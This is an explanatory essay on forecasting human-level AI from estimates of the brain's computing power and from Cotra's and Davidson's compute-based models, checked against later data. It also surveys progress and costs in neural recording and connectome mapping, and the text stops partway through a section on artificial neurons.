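The simplest way to turn growth in computing power into a date for human-level AI is to treat the brain as a computer. A forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, extends the trend in price-performance until an affordable machine can perform as many, and reads off the year. If the brain performs N operations per second, an affordable machine performs M, and price-performance doubles every T years, then

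waiting time = T × log2(N / M)

At the current doubling time of 1.7 years, computers now 1,000 times too slow would be fast enough in about 17 years. A tenfold error in N moves the date by less than six years, so the method works with a rough estimate. But published estimates of N differ by far more than a factor of ten.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists know roughly what it does, and robot vision programs did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

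10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his retina estimate to get 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS) for the whole brain.

The result depends on what the forecaster scales by. In an earlier version, Moravec used the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10^13. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that the figure for the retina is multiplied by 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The researcher Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and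 tightly packed, so scaling by neuron count underestimates the computing power of the rest of the brain.

The figure for the retina itself may be too low. The retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals of individual retinal cells, and these networks use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1,000. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight, since the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

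### An estimate from synapses and firing rates

Other forecasters count the brain's parts. Neurons signal each other through junctions called synapses. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion synapses by 200 calculations per second each and got a total of 2 × 10^16 per second. His 2005 book gave lower figures of 10^14 and 10^15, which he scaled up from computer models of particular brain regions, and an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

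Carlsmith also counted synapses, but used a much lower firing rate. The calculation has four inputs:

- The brain has about 100 billion neurons.
- Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15.
- A synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Energy use makes Kurzweil's 200 implausible, because an average of even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
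- Each spike costs between 1 and 100 FLOP. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set amount, which is one addition. The higher figure leaves room for signals that change over time and for learning.

With the high values for synapses and firing rate and the simplest model of a spike,

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s

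Using all the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and using all the high values gives 10^17. A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Depending on the model, this takes 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 for the whole brain, so including it doesn't change the range.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Carlsmith considered three other methods besides counting parts. One is the functional method, which takes an artificial system that does the work of some part of the brain and scales up its computing to the whole brain. Moravec's calculation is an example. Carlsmith also tried it with an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s when run ten times a second. His middle case assumes that the classifier's work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take 100 times the computing. This gives 10^15 to 10^16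 FLOP/s. Carlsmith likens the problem of choosing these percentages to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that he more or less made them up.

The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. If a computer at body temperature erased bits as ordinary chips do, Landauer's limit would allow it about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on that power. The brain could exceed this figure if it did useful work without erasing a bit each time, but several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that it wastes far too much energy for that. The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. The research group AI Impacts had used this method to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a result Carlsmith did not check.

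| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier version | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses at 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper bound for reproducing a personality | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith | Synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Image classifiers, scaled from visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
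| Carlsmith | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith | Energy limit | at most 7 × 10^21 |

Estimates vary mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter to its abilities. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, the estimate of 10^15 operations per second becomes 10^18. Simulating the chemistry inside cells would take far more.

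Not knowing how a system works can also make an estimate of its computing power too high. An engineer who did not understand Nvidia's V100 chip might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second, when the chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful computing in the same way.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a better design than the brain's might need much less. His range from counting the brain's parts, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans 13 doublings. At the present growth rate, computing power per dollar would take about 23 years to increase that much, so the method cannot narrow the date any further than that.

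### One chip, one data centre and one brain

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, the same as the worked estimate for a brain. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in November 2026, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

| If a brain performs | Brains per H100 | Brains in Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 | 150 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.01 | 15,000 |
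| 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.000001 | 1.5 |

One site could already perform as many operations per second as a brain, even if that takes 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably more than necessary. Processing speed alone is not enough to conclude that an H100 can do what a person does, because a computer also has to store information. Storing one byte for each of 10^15 synapses would take a million gigabytes, the memory of 12,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

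Operations in a brain and in a chip are also suited to different tasks. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a vast number of spikes to do what a chip does in a single step. But nobody knows how to program a chip to use its operations as effectively as a brain uses its spikes.

AI developers use training to make up for what they don't know, but training a system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A forecast based only on when a computer could run a brain leaves out the computing needed for training.

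### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford it. Her report is usually called Bio Anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed its forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

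No one had trained such a model, so Cotra looked to biology for comparable quantities, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Training takes as much computing as |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain performs while a child grows up |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems performed in the course of human evolution |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes would need |
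| Neural network | A network that runs on about as much computing as a brain would need |

The lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP, the amount of computation a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers therefore passed this anchor within three years without reaching human-level AI. One explanation is that a child's brain starts with structure that evolution provided, while a neural network starts from random numbers. The evolution anchor accounts for that head start by including the computation performed by nervous systems throughout evolution. It is by far the largest anchor, and nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms that have simple nervous systems but are extremely numerous.

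Cotra gave most weight to the neural network anchor. In simplified form, it is

training compute = FLOP/s of the network × seconds per example × number of examples

The comparison with the brain supplies the first factor. The second is what Cotra called the horizon, the length of time the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. An example from a project that takes a year requires about 32 million times as much computation as one that takes a second, such as predicting the next word. Cotra therefore calculated separate versions for short, medium and long horizons, and combined all the anchors into one weighted distribution.

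The other half of the model projects what developers can afford:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

For each year, the model gives the probability that this amount meets the requirement. The probability reaches 50% in the early 2050s, or in 2053 according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2022, Cotra revised this median to 2040.

Cotra had little evidence for her forecast of algorithmic progress, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from different years until they matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. The best one from 2019 needed about 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 30% a year,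 because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like this one but not on a model that did not yet exist, and because a transformative model might need advances in several abilities at once.

### Davidson's revision

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* in 2023. Cotra's model takes the rate of progress in hardware and algorithms as given. Davidson let AI systems contribute to both as they became able to do more of the research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers adjust the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

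According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson also expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected AI well beyond human ability within another year.

### The forecasts against later data

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. Astral Codex Ten applies the results to Cotra's model too. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for developers also making training runs longer, but their large error was in algorithmic progress.

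| Growth per year | Forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The forecast for effective compute and the later figure for physical compute alone are both 3.6, which is a coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast of 3.6 and the figure of 10.7, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

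The forecasts look even slower against later estimates. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, faster than Crox's figure of 3.6-fold, which is partly based on company plans. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold to 50-fold a year, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox's figure of 10.7-fold is closer to the conservative estimate in *From AGI to ASI*.

According to Alexander, the gap in the model between 2020 and human-level AI is about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at constant rates of growth.

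| Growth of effective compute per year | Assumption | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | Cotra and Davidson | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7× | The same, with algorithms improving 68% a year | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7× | Crox's update | 12 | 2032 |
| 15× | Fivefold compute, threefold algorithms | 10 | 2030 |
| 50× | Fivefold compute, tenfold algorithms | 7 | 2027 |

These dates are cruder than the real forecasts. Cotra's median is about ten years later than the date in the first row, partly because she expected spending to slow once it reached a certain share of the economy. But the table shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. Using the unadjusted image-classifier figure would have made Cotra's date only about four years earlier.

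When Crox put new numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to about 2030. The corrected growth rates, which Alexander credits for the change, explain only part of it. On their own, they bring full automation of the economy forward to late 2034. The rest comes from a lower estimate of the training compute that full automation requires. That estimate is a judgement based on how much AI research the models of 2024 could already do, and it is much harder to check than a growth rate.

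### Whether the anchors matter

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why engineers should be able to estimate how much computing they need from the amount done by a brain, let alone by all the nematodes that ever lived. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation obsolete. He thought human-level AI was likely well before 2050, because either current methods would work sooner than Cotra thought, or the long wait would give people time to invent better ones.

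Alexander answers that no such break had come by early 2026, and that performance had kept rising fairly predictably with effective compute, as Cotra assumed. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 bent the trend noticeably, but too little to upset a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. This is fair if reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, as Ho and Berg estimated for some tests. But a model that counts only training compute leaves out the computing a system does while it answers, so it could not have anticipated the faster progress since then.

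Alexander also defends the anchors. He writes that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and that Cotra's date would hardly have changed if she had kept only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Including nematodes therefore makes little difference to her date, but this does not show that the middle anchor is right. If the true requirement were a million times lower, the wait at 10.7-fold annual growth would fall from twelve years to six.

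Some evidence about the horizon comes from the evaluator METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people. In February 2026, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the best systems were handling tasks of several hours, approaching a day. By the end of the year they often finished software tasks of a day or more. They still did not match people in all kinds of work, so a horizon of seconds was too short for human-level AI. Alexander thinks years would be too long, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. He cites a guess by the AI Futures forecasting team that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously drive its own improvement.

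The blogger Nostalgebraist had a different objection, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He was mainly thinking of Moore's law, since developers can eventually afford almost any anchor if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough. Moore's law turned out not to be the problem. Most of the error was in the forecast for algorithms, which he also mentioned in passing, along with the single paper behind it.

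Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the same weak point in 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress and criticised Cotra for using single values for uncertain quantities. This helps explain why her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Alexander finds the episode encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast in 2020 that looks prescient today. But human-level AI has not arrived, so he is comparing the corrected model with what forecasters now believe. The data so far test Cotra's growth rates but not yet her estimate of how much computing human-level AI requires.

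A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had settled Cotra's date in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter was not accusing her of deceit, and noted that she later moved her date in the same direction as general opinion, mostly because of reflection and discussion rather than new events. Someone replied in Cotra's defense that she had only one suitable study to use, and that even rounding its result up would have left her date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra had found about five other reasons for an earlier date in her 2022 update, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. The exchange does not settle what influenced Cotra, but it shows that different choices of inputs could have produced dates more than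 ten years apart.

### How Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates turned out

Moravec was right about hardware. He predicted a $10,000 computer with 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he expected cheap machines to match his higher figure of 10^14 in the 2020s. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, the V100 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000.

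In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Epoch AI's price-performance data, $1,000 of AI chips that year bought about 3.5 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, nearly 600 times less. At the present doubling time, $1,000 would buy the amount he predicted around 2039. He had chosen a high figure for the brain and expected price-performance to keep doubling about every year.

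His forecast that machines would pass as human in conversation by the end of the 2020s has held up better, since language models can already pass in short written exchanges. As of late 2026, AI did not yet match people in virtually all domains. If it does around 2030, Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts will have been closer than the one Cotra made in 2020 with a far more careful model.

That would be weak support for their method. Kurzweil's AI forecast is nearly on schedule although his hardware forecast is not, so cheap brain-scale computers cannot explain why the AI forecast has held up. The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time, but OpenAI needed far more than one brain's worth of computing to train GPT-3, the best language model of 2020. Training it on a single V100 GPU running at full speed would have taken about 32 years.

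## How fast tools for recording and mapping brains are improving

Kurzweil's forecast depended on brain research advancing about as fast as computing, and in 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. Progress is easiest to measure for two kinds of tools that can distinguish individual neurons. Neural recording measures the activity of neurons in a living brain. Connectomics uses dead brains to map all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and the resulting map is called a connectome. Both have improved exponentially, but more slowly than doubling every year, and neural recording has physical limits that connectomics does not.

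### Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging

Hospital scanners cover the whole human brain but cannot show individual neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Each cubic millimetre in the image averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). Researchers have to open the skull to follow single neurons.

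One recording method is to insert electrodes into the brain, where they detect the brief voltage change, or spike, when a nearby neuron fires. They take 10,000 to 50,000 readings a second, often enough to time every spike. The most common device, the Neuropixels probe, has thousands of microscopic recording sites along a thin silicon needle. According to Musacchio, in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, each site picks up several neurons and each neuron shows up at several sites, so software has to work out which neuron produced each spike. The largest experiments record several thousand neurons at once, all close to a needle.

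Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens whenever it fires, and film the glow through a window in the skull. They have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex. At that scale, the microscope scans each neuron only about once a second, too rarely to distinguish individual spikes. The usual microscopes also reach only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the tissue, and the deepest reach about 1.3.

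Voltage imaging uses dyes or proteins in the cell membrane that change brightness with the voltage itself, so it can time single spikes. But their brightness changes by only 2% to 50%, compared with more than 1,000% for the best calcium signals. Researchers compensate for the weak signal with stronger light, which damages the cells, and most sessions last only minutes.

| Method | Largest recordings | Speed | Main drawback |
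|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Several thousand neurons | Times every spike | Covers only tissue near the needles |
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million neurons (mouse) | About one image a second at that scale | Slow, and limited to shallow tissue |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands of neurons (zebrafish larva) | Times single spikes | Short sessions and a weak signal |

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm is hard to record, despite having so few neurons, because its head swings and its body twists faster than software can follow.

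### Stevenson and Kording's survey

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers recorded at once had grown at a nearly constant rate, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They forecast two more doublings within 15 years, to about 1,000 neurons. This was too low. By 2025 electrodes could record several thousand neurons at once, and calcium imaging could record about a million.

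In 2021, several people estimated shorter doubling times using a larger collection of studies. The neuroscience blog xcorr fitted the electrode data with a Poisson model, which gives more weight to large counts, and therefore to recent years, than the usual straight line. This shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.5 years. A curve that allowed the growth rate to increase fitted better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. The estimated doubling time for imaging was slightly under two years.

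The narrow interval is misleading. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, so the estimate depends more on the choice of model than on the scatter in the data. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years for the whole period since the 1950s. That average includes the slow early decades, while the shorter estimates depend heavily on a few recent experiments.

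Neuron counts also leave out how often the instrument samples each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues multiplied the number of neurons by the sampling rate and found roughly a 100-fold increase since 2008, a doubling every 2.6 years. Schons puts the increase at 1,000-fold over 40 years, or a doubling every four years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons as they could 25 years ago, which implies a doubling every 3.8 years, close to Schons's figure.

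### Projecting the trend to a whole human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The table shows how long it would be until we could record all of them at once if the trend continued. The starting points are 5,000 neurons for electrodes and 1 million for calcium imaging.

| Method | Doublings needed | Wait at 7.4 years per doubling | Wait at the fastest estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
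| Electrodes | 24 | 178 years | 87 years (3.6 years per doubling) |
| Calcium imaging | 16 | 121 years | 33 years (2 years per doubling) |

The shortest wait would end in the late 2050s, but with only one image a second. Sampling 200 times a second, the benchmark Zanichelli and colleagues use, would take between seven and eight more doublings, or another 15 years.

None of these dates is reliable, because the methods behind the trend would stop working long before they could cover a human brain. Every probe pushes tissue aside and provokes a reaction around it. In one study, surgeons using Neuropixels probes during brain operations recorded up to about 100 neurons per insertion. At that rate, recording a whole brain would take 860 million insertions.

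Recording neurons with light does less mechanical damage, but brain tissue scatters the light. The deepest microscopes can therefore image only 1.3 millimetres into the tissue, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Most of these microscopes move a laser from point to point, so covering more neurons at the same speed requires either less time on each, which makes the signal noisier, or more laser power, which heats the brain and damages cells. To record from a person this way, researchers would also have to genetically modify the person's neurons.

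Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain individually is permanently out of reach, and even their optimistic scenario stops at animals the size of a mouse. "Permanently" may be too strong, since a new method could replace electrodes and light, as GPUs replaced ordinary processors for AI. Ultrasound, for example, travels through soft tissue much better than light, and at high frequencies it could in theory resolve single neurons. But the best resolution so far is about 0.1 millimetres, which is several times too coarse, and higher frequencies fade faster with depth.

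### How researchers map a connectome

Connectomics avoids these limits because it uses dead tissue, which does not move or overheat and can be imaged over several sessions. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so an electron microscope has to photograph the slices in voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across.

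At that resolution a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once and average about 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. With 20 of them running continuously,

5 × 10^17 voxels / (20 × 2 × 10^8 voxels per second) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

or four years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the human brain as 2,400 times the size. The same 20 microscopes would need 9,600 years, so finishing in four would take 48,000 of them.

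Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. One type of AI program, the flood-filling network, starts at a single point and keeps adding neighbouring points that belong to the same cell. Such programs sometimes break one neuron into pieces or join two. Even rare mistakes matter, because a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if the slices are 20 nanometres thick. People therefore proofread the result, which has been the most expensive step.

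Expansion microscopy is an alternative to cutting such thin slices. Researchers embed the tissue in a polymer that swells in water, which enlarges the tissue about 20 times. An ordinary light microscope, which cannot resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres, can then show structures that were originally about 12 nanometres wide. It can also show coloured labels for particular proteins, while electron microscopes produce only grey images. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to trace neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Their standard microscope scanned 17 million voxels a second, about a twelfth the rate of the 91-beam machines, but those machines cost millions of dollars.

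### The largest maps so far

The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, took 16 years, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Researchers traced every neuron by hand. The largest connectome to date maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced its publication in September 2026, after a decade of work by Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus.

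| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Whole roundworm | 302 | Complete |
| 2020 | Half the brain of a female fruit fly | 25,000 | Complete |
| 2024 | Brain of a female fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete |
| 2024 | 1 mm³ of human cortex | About 16,000 cells | 104 cells at release |
| 2025 | 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex | 120,000 | About 2% |
| 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete |

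The number of neurons in the largest complete map has grown 550-fold in 40 years, doubling every 4.4 years on average. Most of the growth is recent, with a doubling time of 2.2 years between the fly maps of 2020 and 2026. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 420 times as many as the 2026 map, so maps would reach the size of a whole mouse brain in about 19 years at the recent pace or 38 at the average pace.

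Projects under way aim to get there sooner. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the facilities for a complete map by 2033. A proofread map of the larval zebrafish brain is also close. It will have fewer neurons than the fly maps, but the zebrafish is a vertebrate, and Google and its partners have recorded the activity and scanned the wiring of the same larva's brain. This makes the map especially useful for anyone trying to emulate a brain in software.

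### The cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the roundworm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. The cost therefore fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving every 5.3 years on average.

| Price per neuron | Mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Human brain (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
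| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At the historical rate, the price would take another 35 years to fall from $100 to $1. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, shows the price approaching $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months.

Even $100 is too low a starting point for mammals, because their neurons are larger and have longer branches. The brain volumes and neuron counts in the project's online *Research Report* (2025) imply that a mouse brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's, and a human brain about 17 times as much. This fits Schons's figure of about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone in rodents. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave a lower estimate in 2023. It estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron,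 while imaging it would cost only $200 million to $300 million.

### How much of the gain came from AI

The best evidence of how much AI has contributed comes from fruit flies. In 2018, researchers needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace one fly neuron by hand. For the map of the female fly brain completed in 2024, people instead corrected the output of an AI program, which took about 19 minutes per neuron and was about 35 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, a 35-fold gain is about 70% of the 165-fold fall in cost since the roundworm was mapped. This suggests that AI contributed more than all other improvements combined, although the comparison is crude because it sets working hours for one animal against total costs for two others.

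AI has since taken over part of the proofreading too. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on people's corrections to the male fly map. They estimated that it could deliver 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading at a fifth of the cost. The program also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a person four years, but this increased completeness by only 1.3 percentage points.

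Faster proofreading would help most with mouse neurons, since proofreading the nearby branches of a single difficult one takes about 40 hours. Google's PATHFINDER program, released in 2025, proposes many ways to join fragments and rejects those whose results do not look like real neurons. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images. Google has since improved the program by also training it on synthetic neurons.

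If Wellcome's entire proofreading bill fell 84-fold, it would drop to between $83 million and $250 million. The total for a mouse brain, including imaging, would fall from $7.2–21.3 billion to about $280–550 million. That reduction is only 25-fold to 39-fold because AI tracing doesn't lower the cost of imaging, which is at least $200 million.

Reducing the cost further requires cheaper chemistry and microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, a "barcode" that appears as a distinct colour after the tissue is expanded. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of the same cell even if a slice between them is missing. E11 Bio (2024) expected the method to cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold. Schons proposes combining barcodes, expansion microscopy and PATHFINDER to produce a mouse connectome in about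 five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

That figure depends on a plan to combine methods that nobody has yet used together on a whole mouse brain. Researchers usually deliver barcodes with viruses, and one of the better viruses for this reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. In the same essay, Schons also gives a higher estimate, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse brain and about $100 billion for the first human one. The lower estimate depends on every part of the plan working, while the higher one depends mainly on proofreading becoming almost automatic, which is much closer to happening.

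Brain research also depends on progress in computing and electronics. Images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 times as much, more than a tenth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. AI compression has shrunk such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. xcorr attributes the rapid progress of imaging in neural recording to cheap light sensors developed for phones and telecommunications. Cheaper computing and electronics speed up brain research, so the two trends in Kurzweil's argument are not independent.

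Schons doubts that AI will speed up every step equally. Chemistry limits how fast tissue can be fixed, stained and expanded, and delays at one step hold up the rest. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, was more optimistic about the biology and thought molecular tools might improve even faster than computers. He expected the bottleneck to move from collecting data to interpreting it.

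### Comparison with computing hardware

| Quantity | Doubling or halving time | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 3.6 to 7.4 years | 3-fold to 7-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | About 2 years | 32-fold |
| Neurons in the largest complete connectome | 4.4 years | 5-fold |
| Cost per mapped neuron | 5.3 years | 4-fold |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
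| Training compute of leading language models | 5.2 months | About 10 million-fold |

Only imaging has improved nearly as fast as the price-performance of AI chips, but it also has the clearest limit on depth. Progress in mapping connectomes has accelerated recently, which the averages don't show. If PATHFINDER's gain holds up on other images, the cost of mapping a neuron could fall faster than the cost of computing for a few years. This faster decline would end once proofreading no longer makes up most of the cost.

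### Funding

Brain research has not had a spending boom like the one behind the growth in training compute. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that NIH funding for neuroscience-related projects more than doubled between 2008 and 2024. The data rate of neural recordings grew 100-fold over roughly the same period, so better tools probably account for most of the progress. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, evidently using a narrow definition. Anthropic spent about 20 times that amount on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

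US funding has since become unreliable. The Transmitter reported in 2025 that the government was cancelling neuroscience grants and awarding fewer new ones. In September 2026, The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) described a funding call from the NIH's main programme for brain technology that gave applicants about a month, which a former recipient called "crazy". In November, scientists and research societies sued over the planned closure of the National Science Foundation's directorate for social and behavioural sciences, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* (2026). The closure would affect psychology and cognitive science more than brain mapping.

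Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding*, warns that the cuts could set American technology back decades. Brain mapping does not yet show such an effect, but the maps published in 2026 rest on years of earlier work. Connectomics is also partly protected because Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute do not depend on federal grants. The NIH's mouse programme and the archives where researchers share their recordings do depend on federal money. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) reports that these archives hold nearly 12 petabytes and lists their reliance on short-term grants as a threat to their continued operation.

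## Whether findings about the brain speed up AI research

Better tools for studying brains bring human-level AI closer only if AI researchers can use what neuroscientists find. Several basic ideas in AI came from biology or psychology, but the clearest examples came from experiments on single neurons or animal behaviour, long before anyone could record thousands of neurons at once.

### Artificial neurons

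In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell. Physiologists already knew that a neuron either fires fully or not at all. As *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* explains, McCulloch treated each neuron as a unit that sets its own state to 0 or 1 by performing logic on the 0s and 1s it receives from other neurons. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are 1, and "or" if it fires when at least one is 1.

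Present-day networks use a more general version:

output = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b)

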